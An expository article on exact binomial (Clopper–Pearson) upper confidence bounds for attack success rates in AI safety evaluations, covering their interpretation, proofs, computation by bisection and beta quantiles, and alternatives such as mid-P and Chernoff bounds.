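# Exact binomial upper confidence bounds for success rates in safety evaluations

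## What does an upper confidence bound on a success rate tell an evaluator?

An exact binomial upper confidence bound is an upper limit on the true rate of an event, calculated from how often the event happened in a fixed number of tests. In safety evaluations of AI systems, the event is usually a bad one, such as a harmful answer. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 independent attempts to get a language model to give instructions it is meant to withhold, and 3 of them work. The observed rate is 3%. The true rate is the share of attempts that would work if the evaluator could keep drawing new ones forever. It is unknown, but the exact 95% upper bound on it is 7.6%, about two and a half times the observed rate. This bound takes one line of code to calculate but is harder to interpret correctly, and people with statistical training often get it wrong.

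### Why 3% is not a limit

Let n be the number of test cases, k the number of successes and p the unknown true success rate. In this example, n = 100 and k = 3. A "success" is whatever event the evaluator counts, which here is an attack that works.

This becomes a standard problem in probability if every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, so that knowing how one turned out would not change the odds for the next. The first condition can hold even though attack prompts differ in how well they work. If the evaluator draws each prompt at random from a large population of prompts, every draw has the same chance of turning up one that works. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats test examples as tosses of one biased coin and calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the model. A hundred rewordings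 of a single jailbreak would badly violate that assumption.

Under these conditions k follows the binomial distribution. The probability that three particular attempts succeed and the other 97 fail is p³(1 − p)⁹⁷, and there are 161,700 ways to choose which three. Adding up terms of this kind gives the probability of k or fewer successes:

P(k or fewer successes) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

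where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of n.

If p were exactly 3%, only 23% of 100-trial evaluations would give exactly 3 successes, and 42% would give 2 or fewer. In that 42%, k/n would be below the true rate, so an evaluator who reported it as a ceiling would be wrong. A model with a true rate of 5% gives three or fewer successes about a quarter of the time. At 8% the probability falls to 3.7%, and at 10% to 0.8%. Three successes in 100 are therefore strong evidence against a true rate of 10% but hardly any evidence against 5%.

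The observed rate typically differs from the true rate p by about one standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n attempts (Hsu 2023, *Some uses of the binomial distribution*). When p is 3% and n is 100, the standard deviation is 1.7 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many attempts. A common shortcut for finding an upper limit is to add two estimated standard deviations to the observed rate, but this is inaccurate for rates near zero, which are the ones safety evaluators hope to see.

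### What the 95% refers to

An upper confidence bound is a rule that assigns a number to each possible count of successes. Before the evaluation, the evaluator chooses an error probability δ, such as 0.05. Whatever the true success rate p is, the assigned number must be no lower than p in at least a fraction 1 − δ of repeated evaluations, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. The exact bound meets this requirement by taking the largest p at which a count no higher than the observed one has probability at least δ. For 100 attempts and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.0% after no successes, 4.7% after one, 6.2% after two and 7.6% after three, rising to 100% when every attempt succeeds.

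Suppose p is 5%. The rule then gives a bound below p when k is 0 or 1, and above p for every larger k. A count of 0 or 1 occurs in 3.7% of evaluations at that rate, so the bound is above p in the other 96.3%. For any other p, the share of evaluations in which the bound falls below p is also at most 5%. "95% confidence" means only this, and it is a property of the whole list of bounds, of which 7.6% is one entry.

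The 95% probability applies before the evaluation, when the bound is random because k is. Afterwards nothing is random, and p either lies below 7.6% or does not. An evaluator therefore cannot say that this model's true rate has a 95% probability of being below 7.6%. The statistician Jerzy Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, asked whether one may make such a statement once the sample is drawn and the limits are known. He replied that "the answer is obviously in the negative", because the quantity being estimated is a constant. He compared such constants to the thousandth decimal of π, which is not random even though he did not know it.

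A rule that works 95% of the time does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being right in a particular case, even if the evaluator knows nothing else. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) calls this inference the "fundamental confidence fallacy" and illustrates the error with a deliberately silly procedure. The procedure takes two independent measurements and reports an interval containing all numbers if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. It captures the true value half the time, yet anyone who looks at the interval knows for certain whether it did.

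The same gap appears in ordinary attack data. Suppose some models in a pool have a true success rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of 10%. An evaluator picks one at random and sees 3 successes in 100 attempts, so the bound is 7.6%. If nine in ten models in the pool have the 10% rate, the probability that this model's rate exceeds the bound is 47%. If only one in ten does, the probability is 1%. Yet even in the first pool, the bound falls below the true rate in only about 2% of all evaluations, counting every possible number of successes. The 95% guarantee holds in both pools, but the probability that the bound is too low for a model with three successes depends on the mix of models in the pool, which the evaluator cannot learn from the 100 attempts. Neyman made much the same point about Bayes' theorem, which would give the probability people want, but only from prior probabilities that they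 usually do not have.

In the attack example, the evaluator can say that either p is at most 7.6% or the count was so low that it had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Morey and colleagues recount that when Neyman first presented confidence intervals in 1934, a discussant named Bowley objected that the data let us conclude only this much. Deciding how likely each possibility is requires a prior. But the statement is true without one, and an evaluator testing a new model seldom has a pool of comparable models from which to take a prior that others would accept.

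Neyman justified confidence intervals by their error rate in the long run, and he pointed out that the long run may consist of quite different problems. If an organisation publishes 95% bounds on jailbreaks for one model and on harmful outputs for another, then over many reports at most about one bound in twenty will be below the true rate. This holds only if the statistical assumptions do. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe coverage as a property of a long sequence of intervals computed from valid models.

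Anyone who publishes a bound should expect readers to misinterpret it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% confidence interval, all false by design, including that the true mean lay inside it with 95% probability. About 2% rejected all six, and more experienced respondents did no better. The 2% figure probably overstates the confusion, since one of the six used the common textbook wording "we can be 95% confident", and later researchers criticised the questionnaire. Still, the 95%-probability reading was a common error across about a dozen studies of confidence intervals.

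The bound and its confidence level are both percentages, and they are easy to confuse. In *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*, Scholz (2007) explains that the bound on p concerns future operation under the same conditions, while δ, which is one minus the confidence level, is the chance that the data already collected have misled the evaluator. The evaluator can make δ as small as desired, but this raises the bound. For 3 successes in 100 trials, moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises it from 7.6% to 9.7%. How to trade one risk against the other is a matter of judgement, and Scholz knew of no research that had settled it.

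### One side or two

The more familiar way to report 3 successes in 100 is a two-sided 95% interval, which runs from 0.6% to 8.5% by the exact method. Its upper end is higher than the one-sided 95% bound of 7.6% because the two-sided interval divides the 5% error probability between the two ends, with at most 2.5% for each. On its own, 8.5% is a one-sided 97.5% upper bound. An evaluator who needs only an upper bound can allocate the whole 5% to that side.

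Quoting the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval as a "95% upper bound" is harmless, because the confidence is actually higher than 95%. It is a more serious mistake to combine two one-sided 95% bounds and call the result a 95% interval. For this result, those bounds are 0.8% and 7.6%, and the interval between them has guaranteed coverage of only 90% because, as Langford notes, the two error probabilities add.

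Whether an evaluator needs an upper or a lower bound depends on the claim. In Neyman's examples, a buyer of manufactured goods wants an upper limit on the percentage defective, while someone testing seed wants a lower limit on the percentage that germinates. A safety claim is like the buyer's case, because "This attack works less than 10% of the time" is false only if p is 10% or more. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) is about language models that screen inputs for attacks. The counted event is an attack that the screen misses, so the certificate is a one-sided upper bound on the miss rate.

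A claim that a danger exists needs a lower bound. A high upper bound will not do, because it may reflect nothing more than a small test: no successes in 10 attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 26%, and that is no sign of weakness in the model. With 3 successes in 100, the evaluator can claim at 95% confidence that the attack works at least 0.8% of the time. (A single genuine success already proves that p is not zero. What the lower bound adds is a frequency, and after one success in 100 it is a mere 0.05%.)

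When an evaluator sees no harmful outputs, the lower bound on the success rate is zero, however many cases were run. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this result at 99% confidence after sampling a model's outputs. It describes this as a major limitation of the method, because a lower bound above zero takes an exceedingly large number of samples when the harm is rare. This makes it hard to show that a rare harm occurs. For a safety claim, however, seeing no harmful outputs is the best possible result, and with 100 attempts it gives an upper bound of 3.0% at 95% confidence.

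### From Clopper and Pearson to Langford

Clopper and Pearson introduced the exact limits in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934), three years before Neyman's full theory. They began by arguing that a single estimate "is of little use unless associated with a measure of its reliability". Statisticians of the time attached a "probable error" to the estimate and treated three probable errors on either side as safe limits. Clopper and Pearson objected that it was hard to tell exactly what probability such limits carried or how far off the probable error itself might be. Building on R. A. Fisher's work, they proposed a rule that assigns two limits to every combination of n and k, and they defined confidence in the rule as the proportion of its predictions that prove correct in the long run. Computing the limits by hand was laborious, so they supplied charts for reading them off and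 for planning sample sizes.

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) describes the Clopper–Pearson interval as by far the most widely used exact interval. Some regulators require exact intervals because their actual coverage cannot fall below the stated level. These intervals are called exact because they have this guarantee and use the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation. Their coverage can still be higher than the stated 95%, as the 96.3% above shows.

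In 2005, Langford wrote that many people in machine learning computed the average error on a test set, estimated its variance, pretended that the distribution was Gaussian and cut off the tails at two standard deviations. He called this "a relic of times when computational effort was expensive", restated the Clopper–Pearson limit as the "test set bound" and argued that researchers should report results with it instead. He also described the bound as a game between a learner, who must commit to a classifier before seeing any test examples, and a verifier, who needs convincing that the classifier works. A developer and an outside safety evaluator have roughly the same relationship.

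Langford's theorem about a classifier's errors also applies to an attack's successes, because the binomial formula needs only an event that either happens or does not, with probability p each time. The evaluator replaces "error" with "success" and Langford's m examples with n test cases. The evaluator does need to keep track of which event the number describes. If the attack succeeds in 3 of 100 test cases, the upper bound on its success rate is 7.6%. Counting the 97 refusals instead gives a lower bound of 92.4% on the refusal rate.

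## How does inverting the binomial distribution produce the bound?

The binomial formula gives the probability of each possible count for a given true rate. An evaluator knows the count and wants to learn about the rate, so they use the formula in reverse. The exact upper bound is the rate above which a count as low as the observed one would be too improbable.

### The definition and the guarantee

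Fix n, and write F(k, p) for the probability of k or fewer successes when the true rate is p, known as the lower tail of the binomial distribution. Langford defines the bound for an observed count k (Definition 3.2, "binomial tail inversion") as

U(k) = the largest p for which F(k, p) ≥ δ

With 3 successes in 100 and δ = 0.05, a rate of 5% qualifies and a rate of 8% does not. The largest rate that qualifies is 7.57%.

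The published tutorial's written definition has "k or more" successes where it should have "k or fewer". With "k or more", the largest qualifying rate would be 100% whatever the data, because the probability of k or more successes is 1 at p = 100%. The formula next to it correctly adds the terms from 0 to k, and Langford's (2005) summer-school slides on the same material, *Practical Generalization Bounds*, use "k or fewer".

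Theorem 3.3, the test set bound, is the guarantee. Whatever the true rate p, and for any δ above 0 and up to 1,

P(p ≤ U(k)) ≥ 1 − δ

where k is the random count that the evaluation will produce.

### Why the guarantee holds

The argument relies on the fact that, for any k below n, the tail probability F(k, p) falls steadily as p rises, from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 100%. To see why, suppose each of the n test cases is assigned an independent random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and counts as a success if its number is below p. Each case then succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, as the binomial model requires. If p rises while the numbers stay fixed, some failures may become successes, but no success can become a failure. The number of successes can therefore only grow or stay the same, so the probability that it is k or lower goes down.

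Scholz proves the same fact by calculus. Differentiating the sum makes all the terms but one cancel, which leaves

dF/dp = −(n − k) · C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k − 1)

and this is negative for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the true rate is 8%, with n = 100 and δ = 0.05. The evaluator does not know this rate, but we can use it in the proof. At this rate, F is 0.02% for a count of 0, 0.2% for 1, 1.1% for 2, 3.7% for 3 and 9.0% for 4.

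If the evaluation gives 4 or more successes, the tail at 8% is at least 9.0%, which is more than δ. So 8% is one of the qualifying rates, and the bound holds because U(k), the largest of them, is at least 8%.

If the evaluation gives 3 or fewer successes, the probability of getting that many or fewer at a success rate of 8% is at most 3.7%, so 8% does not qualify. No higher rate qualifies either, because this probability falls as the rate rises. U(k) is therefore less than 8%, which means the bound is below the true rate.

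The bound therefore misses exactly when the count is 3 or lower, and at a true rate of 8% that happens in 3.7% of evaluations. The same reasoning works for any rate. Given p, let c be the largest count for which F(c, p) is below δ. The bound misses when the count is c or lower, which happens with probability F(c, p), and this is below δ by the choice of c. If even F(0, p) is at least δ, there is no such c and the bound never misses. For n = 100 this happens at every rate up to 2.95%, the lowest bound the rule can give.

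Independence and a constant rate matter only where the argument uses F(c, p) as the real probability of a low count. If the outcomes are correlated, that probability may be much larger than F(c, p), and the last step fails.

Langford's slides have a shorter version labelled "World's easiest proof". With probability at least 1 − δ, the tail for the observed count is at least δ at the true rate. The true rate then qualifies, so the largest qualifying rate is at least as high. This version doesn't rely on the tail falling as p rises. Because the tail does fall, the qualifying rates form an unbroken range from 0 to U(k), so the bound excludes every implausible rate and a computer can find it by a simple search.

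### The picture of tail cuts

Langford also presents the proof as four graphs. The first shows the binomial distributions for several candidate true error rates. In the second, Langford cuts off the lower tail of each distribution, removing as many of the lowest counts as possible while keeping their total probability at or below δ. The third adds the observed error rate and shows only the distributions whose removed tail does not include it. The fourth shows only the remaining distribution with the highest true error rate, and that rate is the bound.

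Here is the same procedure for 3 successes in 100, with δ = 0.05:

| Candidate rate | Counts in the cut tail | Probability of the tail | Does the rate survive a count of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 4.8% | yes |
| 5% | 0 to 1 | 3.7% | yes |
| 7% | 0 to 2 | 2.6% | yes |
| 8% | 0 to 3 | 3.7% | no |
| 10% | 0 to 4 | 2.4% | no |

As the candidate rate rises, the lower tail of the binomial distribution includes more counts. The upper bound, between 7% and 8%, is the rate at which the tail first includes the observed count of 3.

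Each row is also a hypothesis test. Scholz tests the hypothesis that the true rate equals some value p₀ against the alternative that it is lower. The p-value is F(k, p₀), and the test rejects p₀ when this is too small. The upper bound is the upper end of the set of rates that the test does not reject. Statisticians call this "inverting" a test. The R Project, which maintains the statistical language R, describes Clopper–Pearson intervals as the result of inverting the exact binomial test.

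### Calculating the bound

For most counts, U(k) has no algebraic formula because F(k, p) = δ is a polynomial equation of degree n. But the tail only falls as p rises, so bisection finds the bound quickly. It starts with the range from 0 to 1 and calculates the tail at the midpoint. If the tail is δ or more, the bound is at or above the midpoint, and otherwise it is below. Bisection then keeps the half that contains the bound and repeats.

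For 3 successes in 100, the tails at the midpoints 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 are all below 5%, so the bound is lower than 0.125. At 0.0625 the tail is 12.2%, so the bound is higher than that. At 0.09375 it is 1.3%, so the bound is lower. These five steps narrow the range to between 6.25% and 9.375%, and after twenty steps it is less than a millionth wide. It makes sense to report the upper end of the final range and to round upward, since the guarantee still holds for a number slightly above U(k) but not for one below it.

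*Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, an early draft of Langford's thesis, also recommends binary search. It justifies the search by saying that the tail is convex in p. This is wrong for most counts, but the search only needs the tail to decrease as p increases. The draft's advice to work with the logarithm of the tail is sound. With 100,000 test cases and p = 1%, the probability of no successes is about 10⁻⁴³⁷, which is too small for an ordinary floating-point number. A program that starts from this term and computes each later term by multiplying the previous one will get zero for the whole sum.

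For n = 100 the results are:

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.95% | 4.50% |
| 1 | 1% | 4.66% | 6.45% |
| 2 | 2% | 6.16% | 8.14% |
| 3 | 3% | 7.57% | 9.70% |

Anyone with a calculator can check an entry. For 3 successes, put p = 0.0757 into the four terms of the tail:

- no successes: 0.9243¹⁰⁰ = 0.038%
- one success: 100 · 0.0757 · 0.9243⁹⁹ = 0.312%
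- two successes: 4,950 · 0.0757² · 0.9243⁹⁸ = 1.266%
- three successes: 161,700 · 0.0757³ · 0.9243⁹⁷ = 3.387%

They add up to 5.00%. At p = 0.0758 the total is 4.97%, which is too low, so the bound lies between the two values of p. More than two thirds of the tail comes from the last term. An evaluator who left it out would be using the probability of fewer than 3 successes, and would get the bound for a count of 2.

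### A beta quantile without a prior

The second method needs no search, or rather it leaves the search to a standard library function. For k below n,

U(k) = the 1 − δ quantile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution

The beta distributions are a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1, and the 1 − δ quantile is the point with probability 1 − δ below it. The beta distribution used here comes from inverting the binomial distribution, whereas those in Bayesian statistics usually describe belief about an unknown rate.

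There are k or fewer successes exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest of the n random numbers that decided the test cases is at least p. With 100 cases, for example, there are 3 or fewer successes exactly when the fourth smallest number is at least p. By a standard result, the (k + 1)th smallest of n uniform random numbers has a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, so F(k, p) is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least p. Setting this probability to δ leaves probability 1 − δ below p, so p is the 1 − δ quantile of the distribution, as in the formula.

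The beta variable in this argument is the position of one of the sorted random numbers. The true rate p is fixed, so it needs no prior. Scholz reaches the same identity from the derivative above, which is the negative of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) density.

A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) instead. For 3 successes in 100, its 95% quantile is 7.50%, slightly lower than the exact bound. Brainder's *Confidence intervals for Bernoulli trials* lists Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½) for the Jeffreys prior, another common default. Its 95% quantile is about 6.9%. A Bayesian analysis reproduces the exact bound only with a "prior" proportional to 1/(1 − p), which has infinite total area and so is not a probability distribution. Hardly anyone would choose it to describe their beliefs about a model before testing it.

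When every test case is a success, k = n and the beta formula breaks down because its second parameter would be zero. Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, define the bound as the rate at which the tail equals δ. That definition doesn't work here either, because the probability of n or fewer successes in n cases is 1 at every rate and so never equals 0.05. Definition 3.2 still gives a bound of 100%, because every rate qualifies and 100% is the largest. This is sensible, since a model that failed every test gives no grounds for a bound below 100%. With 99 successes in 100 cases, the bound is 99.95%.

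In Python, the two methods look like this:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta, binom

def upper_by_bisection(k, n, delta=0.05):
    if k == n:
        return 1.0
    lo, hi = 0.0, 1.0
    for _ in range(50):
        mid = (lo + hi) / 2
        if binom.cdf(k, n, mid) >= delta:
            lo = mid
        else:
            hi = mid
    return hi

def upper_by_beta(k, n, delta=0.05):
    return 1.0 if k == n else beta.ppf(1 - delta, k + 1, n - k)
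```

Both return 0.0757 for `(3, 100)`. Scholz gives another value to check against, 0.01212334 for 12 successes in 1,600 trials. He also gives the equivalent commands, `qbeta(0.95, k + 1, n - k)` in R and `BETAINV(0.95, k + 1, n - k)` in Excel.

Ready-made functions also exist, but their default settings can mislead. SciPy's `binomtest` is two-sided by default and gives an upper limit of 8.5% for 3 successes in 100. To get 7.57%, the user has to set `alternative="less"` and then request the confidence interval, which uses the Clopper–Pearson method by default. The Python library statsmodels defaults to a normal approximation, so the user has to select the `beta` method instead.

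### When there are no successes

With k = 0 the tail has a single term, (1 − p)^n, and the equation has an exact solution:

(1 − p)^n = δ, so U(0) = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For 100 cases and δ = 0.05 this is 1 − 0.05^0.01, or 2.95%.

A simpler expression follows from the fact that 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p). It follows that (1 − p)^n is at most e^(−pn), which equals δ when p = ln(1/δ)/n. The tail at that rate is therefore δ or less, and the exact bound cannot be higher:

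U(0) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

The natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is 2.996. Rounding it up to 3 gives the "rule of three": after no successes in n cases, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. For n = 100, the exact bound is 2.95%, 2.996/n gives 2.996%, and 3/n gives 3%. Both approximations raise the bound slightly, so the confidence level is still at least 95%. They raise it more in small tests. With 10 cases, the exact bound is 25.9% and the rule of three gives 30%. At 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

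Langford's Corollary 3.4 states the logarithmic version as an implication: with probability at least 1 − δ, if there are no observed errors, the true error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n. The implication holds automatically in any evaluation with at least one error, because its condition is then false. Like any confidence statement, it does not give the probability that a particular model with no observed errors has a true error rate below the limit.

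The rule 3/n applies to one-sided 95% bounds. Bland's *Detecting a single event* gives an upper limit of 3.6% after no events in 100 cases because it uses a two-sided 95% interval, for which the rule would be 3.7/n. Two reports can therefore correctly give different "95%" limits for the same result of no events.

An evaluator who plans a two-sided interval but switches to the smaller one-sided upper limit after seeing no successes can lose the guaranteed coverage, even though the interval's lower limit is already zero. MIT's *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015), a set of course notes, shows this with a 99% interval for 20 cases. After no successes, the two-sided interval has an upper limit of 23.3%. Switching lowers this to 20.6%, and for some true rates the coverage of the whole procedure then falls to 98.7%. Coverage falls because the evaluator would still have used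 two-sided intervals for the other counts, and those intervals already use part of the allowed error. Choosing a one-sided upper bound before the test avoids this problem.

Another habit is to assume that the next case would have been the first success and report 1/(n + 1), about 1% after 100 cases without a success. Scholz regards this as a reasonable if somewhat cautious estimate of the rate, but it is a weak upper bound. Solving the zero-success formula for its confidence level gives only about 63%.

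For counts above zero, the inequalities of Hoeffding and Chernoff yield formulas of similar simplicity, but they are looser than the exact bound.

### The lower bound and a misprinted theorem

A lower bound comes from the same argument with the direction reversed. A high count is evidence against low rates, so the relevant tail is now the probability of k or more successes, which rises with p:

L(k) = the smallest p for which P(k or more successes) ≥ δ

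If the true rate is p, L(k) exceeds p only when the count falls in an upper tail whose probability is below δ. For k above 0, L(k) is the δ quantile of the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, and L(0) is zero. Having k or more successes is the same as having n − k or fewer failures, so L(k) equals 1 − U(n − k), and a program that calculates upper bounds needs no second function for lower bounds.

Langford's Theorem 3.9 uses a different formula, the smallest p for which 1 − F(k, p) is at least δ. But F(k, p) includes the probability of exactly k successes, so 1 − F(k, p) is the probability of k + 1 or more. The correct expression is 1 − F(k − 1, p).

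The extreme counts show that this matters. If all 100 cases are successes, the probability of 101 or more is zero at every rate, so no p qualifies and the printed theorem gives no bound. The correct formula gives δ^(1/n), or 97.0%, which is the rule of three applied to failures. If there are no successes, the printed formula gives the smallest rate at which one or more successes has probability 5%, which is 0.05%. When the true rate is zero, every evaluation ends with no successes, so this "95% lower bound" is always wrong.

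In between, the printed formula gives each count the bound for the next higher count. For 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes in 100, it gives lower bounds of 0.05%, 0.36%, 0.82% and 1.38%, when the correct ones are 0, 0.05%, 0.36% and 0.82%. At a true rate of 1.3%, its bound would exceed the true rate whenever the count was 3 or higher, which happens in 14% of evaluations instead of at most 5%. The error therefore exaggerates the evidence for someone trying to prove that a model is dangerous.

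The source file of Langford's manuscript contains the same formula, so the mistake did not arise in typesetting. Scholz, the MIT notes and SciPy's code all use the probability of k or more. SciPy evaluates the upper tail from k − 1 so that it includes k.

Langford's numerical example also agrees with the correct version. For 38 errors in 100 and δ = 0.1, split into 0.05 for each end, the tutorial gives an exact interval of 0.30 to 0.47. The probability of 38 or more errors reaches 5% at an error rate of 0.299, which rounds to the printed 0.30. The formula in Theorem 3.9 would have given a lower end of 0.308, which rounds to 0.31.

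## How tight is the exact bound, and what do simpler guaranteed formulas cost?

For almost every true success rate, an exact 95% upper bound falls below that rate in fewer than the permitted 5% of evaluations. Statisticians call such a bound conservative, and this one is conservative because the number of successes is always a whole number.

### How often the bound misses

With 100 test cases, the possible bounds are 2.95%, 4.66%, 6.16%, 7.57% and so on up to 100%. The bound cannot miss when the true rate is below the lowest of these. Just above 2.95%, the bound misses whenever there are no successes, which happens in about 5% of evaluations. As the true rate rises, a count of zero is still the only one that causes a miss, but it becomes rarer, and the miss probability falls to 0.9% at a true rate of 4.6%. Just above 4.66%, a count of one also causes a miss, and the probability jumps back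 to 5%. It falls to 1.3% before the next jump, at 6.16%, and to 1.6% before the one after that.

Coverage therefore follows a sawtooth pattern as the true rate changes. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, plot it for 97.5% upper bounds with 20 cases, and it is commonly above 98.5% and sometimes above 99.5%. Scholz shows that if a bound exactly equal to the true rate p counts as a miss, the miss probability equals the full allowed error probability δ when p is one of the possible bounds below 100%, and is smaller everywhere else.

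The miss probability varies most when events are rare. It averages only 2.3% for true rates between 2.95% and 4.66%, but stays between about 3% and 5% for true rates around 50%. Safety evaluators usually hope for rates near zero, where the bound is most conservative.

Langford's tutorial calls the test set bound "essentially, perfectly tight" and adds that, for a large enough true error rate, it fails exactly a share δ of the time. With 100 cases, that is true only at 100 particular rates, not at the rates between them. In general, no smaller error probability can be guaranteed for the same list of bounds, because at some true rate they would fail more often than that. The tutorial also describes the method as never optimistic. This is true of its stated error probability, but a single bound can be too low, as happens one time in twenty when the true rate is just above 4.66%.

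### Why no other rule gives lower bounds

If a rule depends only on the count and its bound never falls as the count rises, it cannot use the spare error probability to give smaller upper bounds than the exact one.

Suppose that V is such a rule, that it keeps the guarantee, and that V(k) is below U(k) for some count k. Choose a rate p between V(k) and U(k). V's bound is below p at count k and at every lower count, because its bounds for lower counts are no higher than V(k). Its miss probability at p is therefore at least F(k, p). But F(k, p) is greater than δ, because p is below U(k) and the tail falls as the rate rises. V therefore breaks the guarantee at p, which contradicts the assumption.

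For example, a rule might report an upper bound of 7% for 3 successes in 100 instead of the exact 7.57%. If the true rate is 7.2%, its bound is too low whenever there are 3 or fewer successes, which happens in 6.5% of evaluations.

*Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022) credits this notion of optimality to the statistician Robert Buehler and notes that the Clopper–Pearson bound satisfies it when the trials are independent and share one success rate. In *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) prove a much more general version, stated for lower bounds. For any ranking of the possible outcomes, the bound built from the tail probabilities is at least as tight, for every outcome, as any other valid bound that respects the ranking.

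So a fixed rule can beat the exact bound only by ranking the counts differently. For example, a rule could report 7% after exactly 3 successes in 100 and 100% after any other count. Its bound is too low only when the true rate is above 7% and there are exactly 3 successes, and at any such rate the probability of exactly 3 successes is below 5%. The rule therefore keeps the guarantee and beats the exact bound at 3 successes, but nobody would use it because it reports 100% even after no successes.

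Two-sided intervals can be improved more than one-sided bounds, because a rule can move error probability from one end to the other as the rate changes. Schilling and Doi, in *A Coverage Probability Approach to Finding an Optimal Binomial Confidence Procedure*, describe several two-sided methods that keep the guarantee and give shorter intervals on average than Clopper–Pearson, but these methods tend to behave oddly. With no successes in 20 cases, one of the older methods gives a 90% set that contains the rates from 0 to 12.7% and from 14.1% to 14.7%, but none in between. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* points out that with another method, which gives the shortest intervals of all, the 90% interval is not always inside the 95% interval. An evaluator who wants only an upper bound has no reason to consider these methods.

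### Counting part of the observed result

To get a lower number, the evaluator has to weaken the guarantee or bring in something other than the count. The two best-known ways of doing so use the same equation:

F(k − 1, p) + v · P(exactly k successes) = δ

Here v is the fraction of the observed count's probability that is included in the tail. The exact bound includes all of it (v = 1). Setting v = 0 gives the exact bound for one fewer success. For 3 successes in 100, the result therefore ranges from 6.16% at v = 0 to 7.57% at v = 1.

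The mid-P bound sets v to ½. It is 7.0% for 3 successes in 100 cases and 2.3% for no successes, compared with an exact bound of 2.95% for no successes. The reduction is about the size theory predicts. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, the exact upper bound is on average about 1/(2n) further from the true rate than good approximate bounds, or half a percentage point for 100 cases.

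The drawback of the mid-P bound is that its miss probability can exceed δ. When the true rate is just above 2.28%, the bound misses whenever there are no successes, which happens in 10% of evaluations, twice the stated 5%. This is the worst case, and it occurs at the result a safety evaluator most wants to report. In general, when the true rate is just above the mid-P bound for a count k, the miss probability is δ plus half the probability of k successes. That half is at most δ, so the miss probability never exceeds 2δ. For k = 3, it is 7.4%.

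Garthwaite and colleagues defend mid-P by a different standard, calling a bound "locally correct" if its coverage, averaged over the rates between any two neighbouring jumps, is at least the stated level. They find that mid-P meets this standard at all the usual confidence levels for samples of up to 200. As the true rate rises from 2.28% to 4.05%, for instance, mid-P's miss probability falls from 10% to 1.6%, averaging 4.6%. This offers some reassurance to someone who computes bounds for many models with different rates, but less to someone testing a single model, because its rate is fixed.

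*Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) compares 55 methods and recommends mid-P for general use. It recommends Clopper–Pearson for comparing an observed proportion with a theoretical one in a strictly controlled or heavily regulated setting, such as a clinical trial. A safety evaluation used to decide whether a model's attack rate is below a fixed limit looks much more like the second case.

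The other approach, which W. L. Stevens proposed in 1950, draws v at random between 0 and 1. *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability* (Kabaila, 2013) shows that the miss probability then equals δ at every true rate, so the saw teeth disappear. The randomised limits are also always inside the Clopper–Pearson ones. The optimality proof still holds, because it covers only rules that depend on the count alone.

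Hardly anyone uses the method. Two analysts with the same data will report different bounds, because the bound depends partly on a random number, v, that has nothing to do with the model. A developer could also keep drawing until a small v came up. Kabaila considers having a reputable website issue the random numbers and keep a public record of them. That would prevent redrawing, but the bound would still depend on an irrelevant number. If there are no successes and v is below 0.05, no rate satisfies the equation and the bound is zero. In one out of twenty evaluations with no successes, the evaluator would therefore have to report that 100 cases without a harmful output had ruled out every positive rate. The method can't avoid this, because when the true rate is tiny, almost every evaluation ends with no successes, and the bound must still fall below the true rate 5% of the time.

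A variant by E. L. Korn takes v from the order of the data, using a statistic that is small when the successes come early. Everyone with the same records then gets the same bound. But three jailbreaks in 100 attempts would give a bound of 6.2% if they came in the first three attempts and 7.6% if they came in the last three. This difference is hard to justify to a reader, because the order of independent attempts holds no information about p. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) notes that mid-P is far more popular than randomisation because no arbitrary number affects the result.

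### The Chernoff and Hoeffding formulas

The Chernoff and Hoeffding formulas are looser but also keep the guarantee, and they are still common in machine learning papers. Langford derives them by replacing the tail F(k, p) with a larger, simpler expression.

Let X be the random number of successes and λ any positive number. X is at most k exactly when e^(−λX) is at least e^(−λk). By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Since the cases are independent, the mean of e^(−λX) is (1 − p + p·e^(−λ))^n, and so

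F(k, p) ≤ e^(λk) · (1 − p + p·e^(−λ))^n

This is true for every positive λ. Write q for the observed rate k/n, and suppose that p is greater than q. Choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the relative-entropy Chernoff bound:

F(k, p) ≤ e^(−n · KL(q, p)), where KL(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

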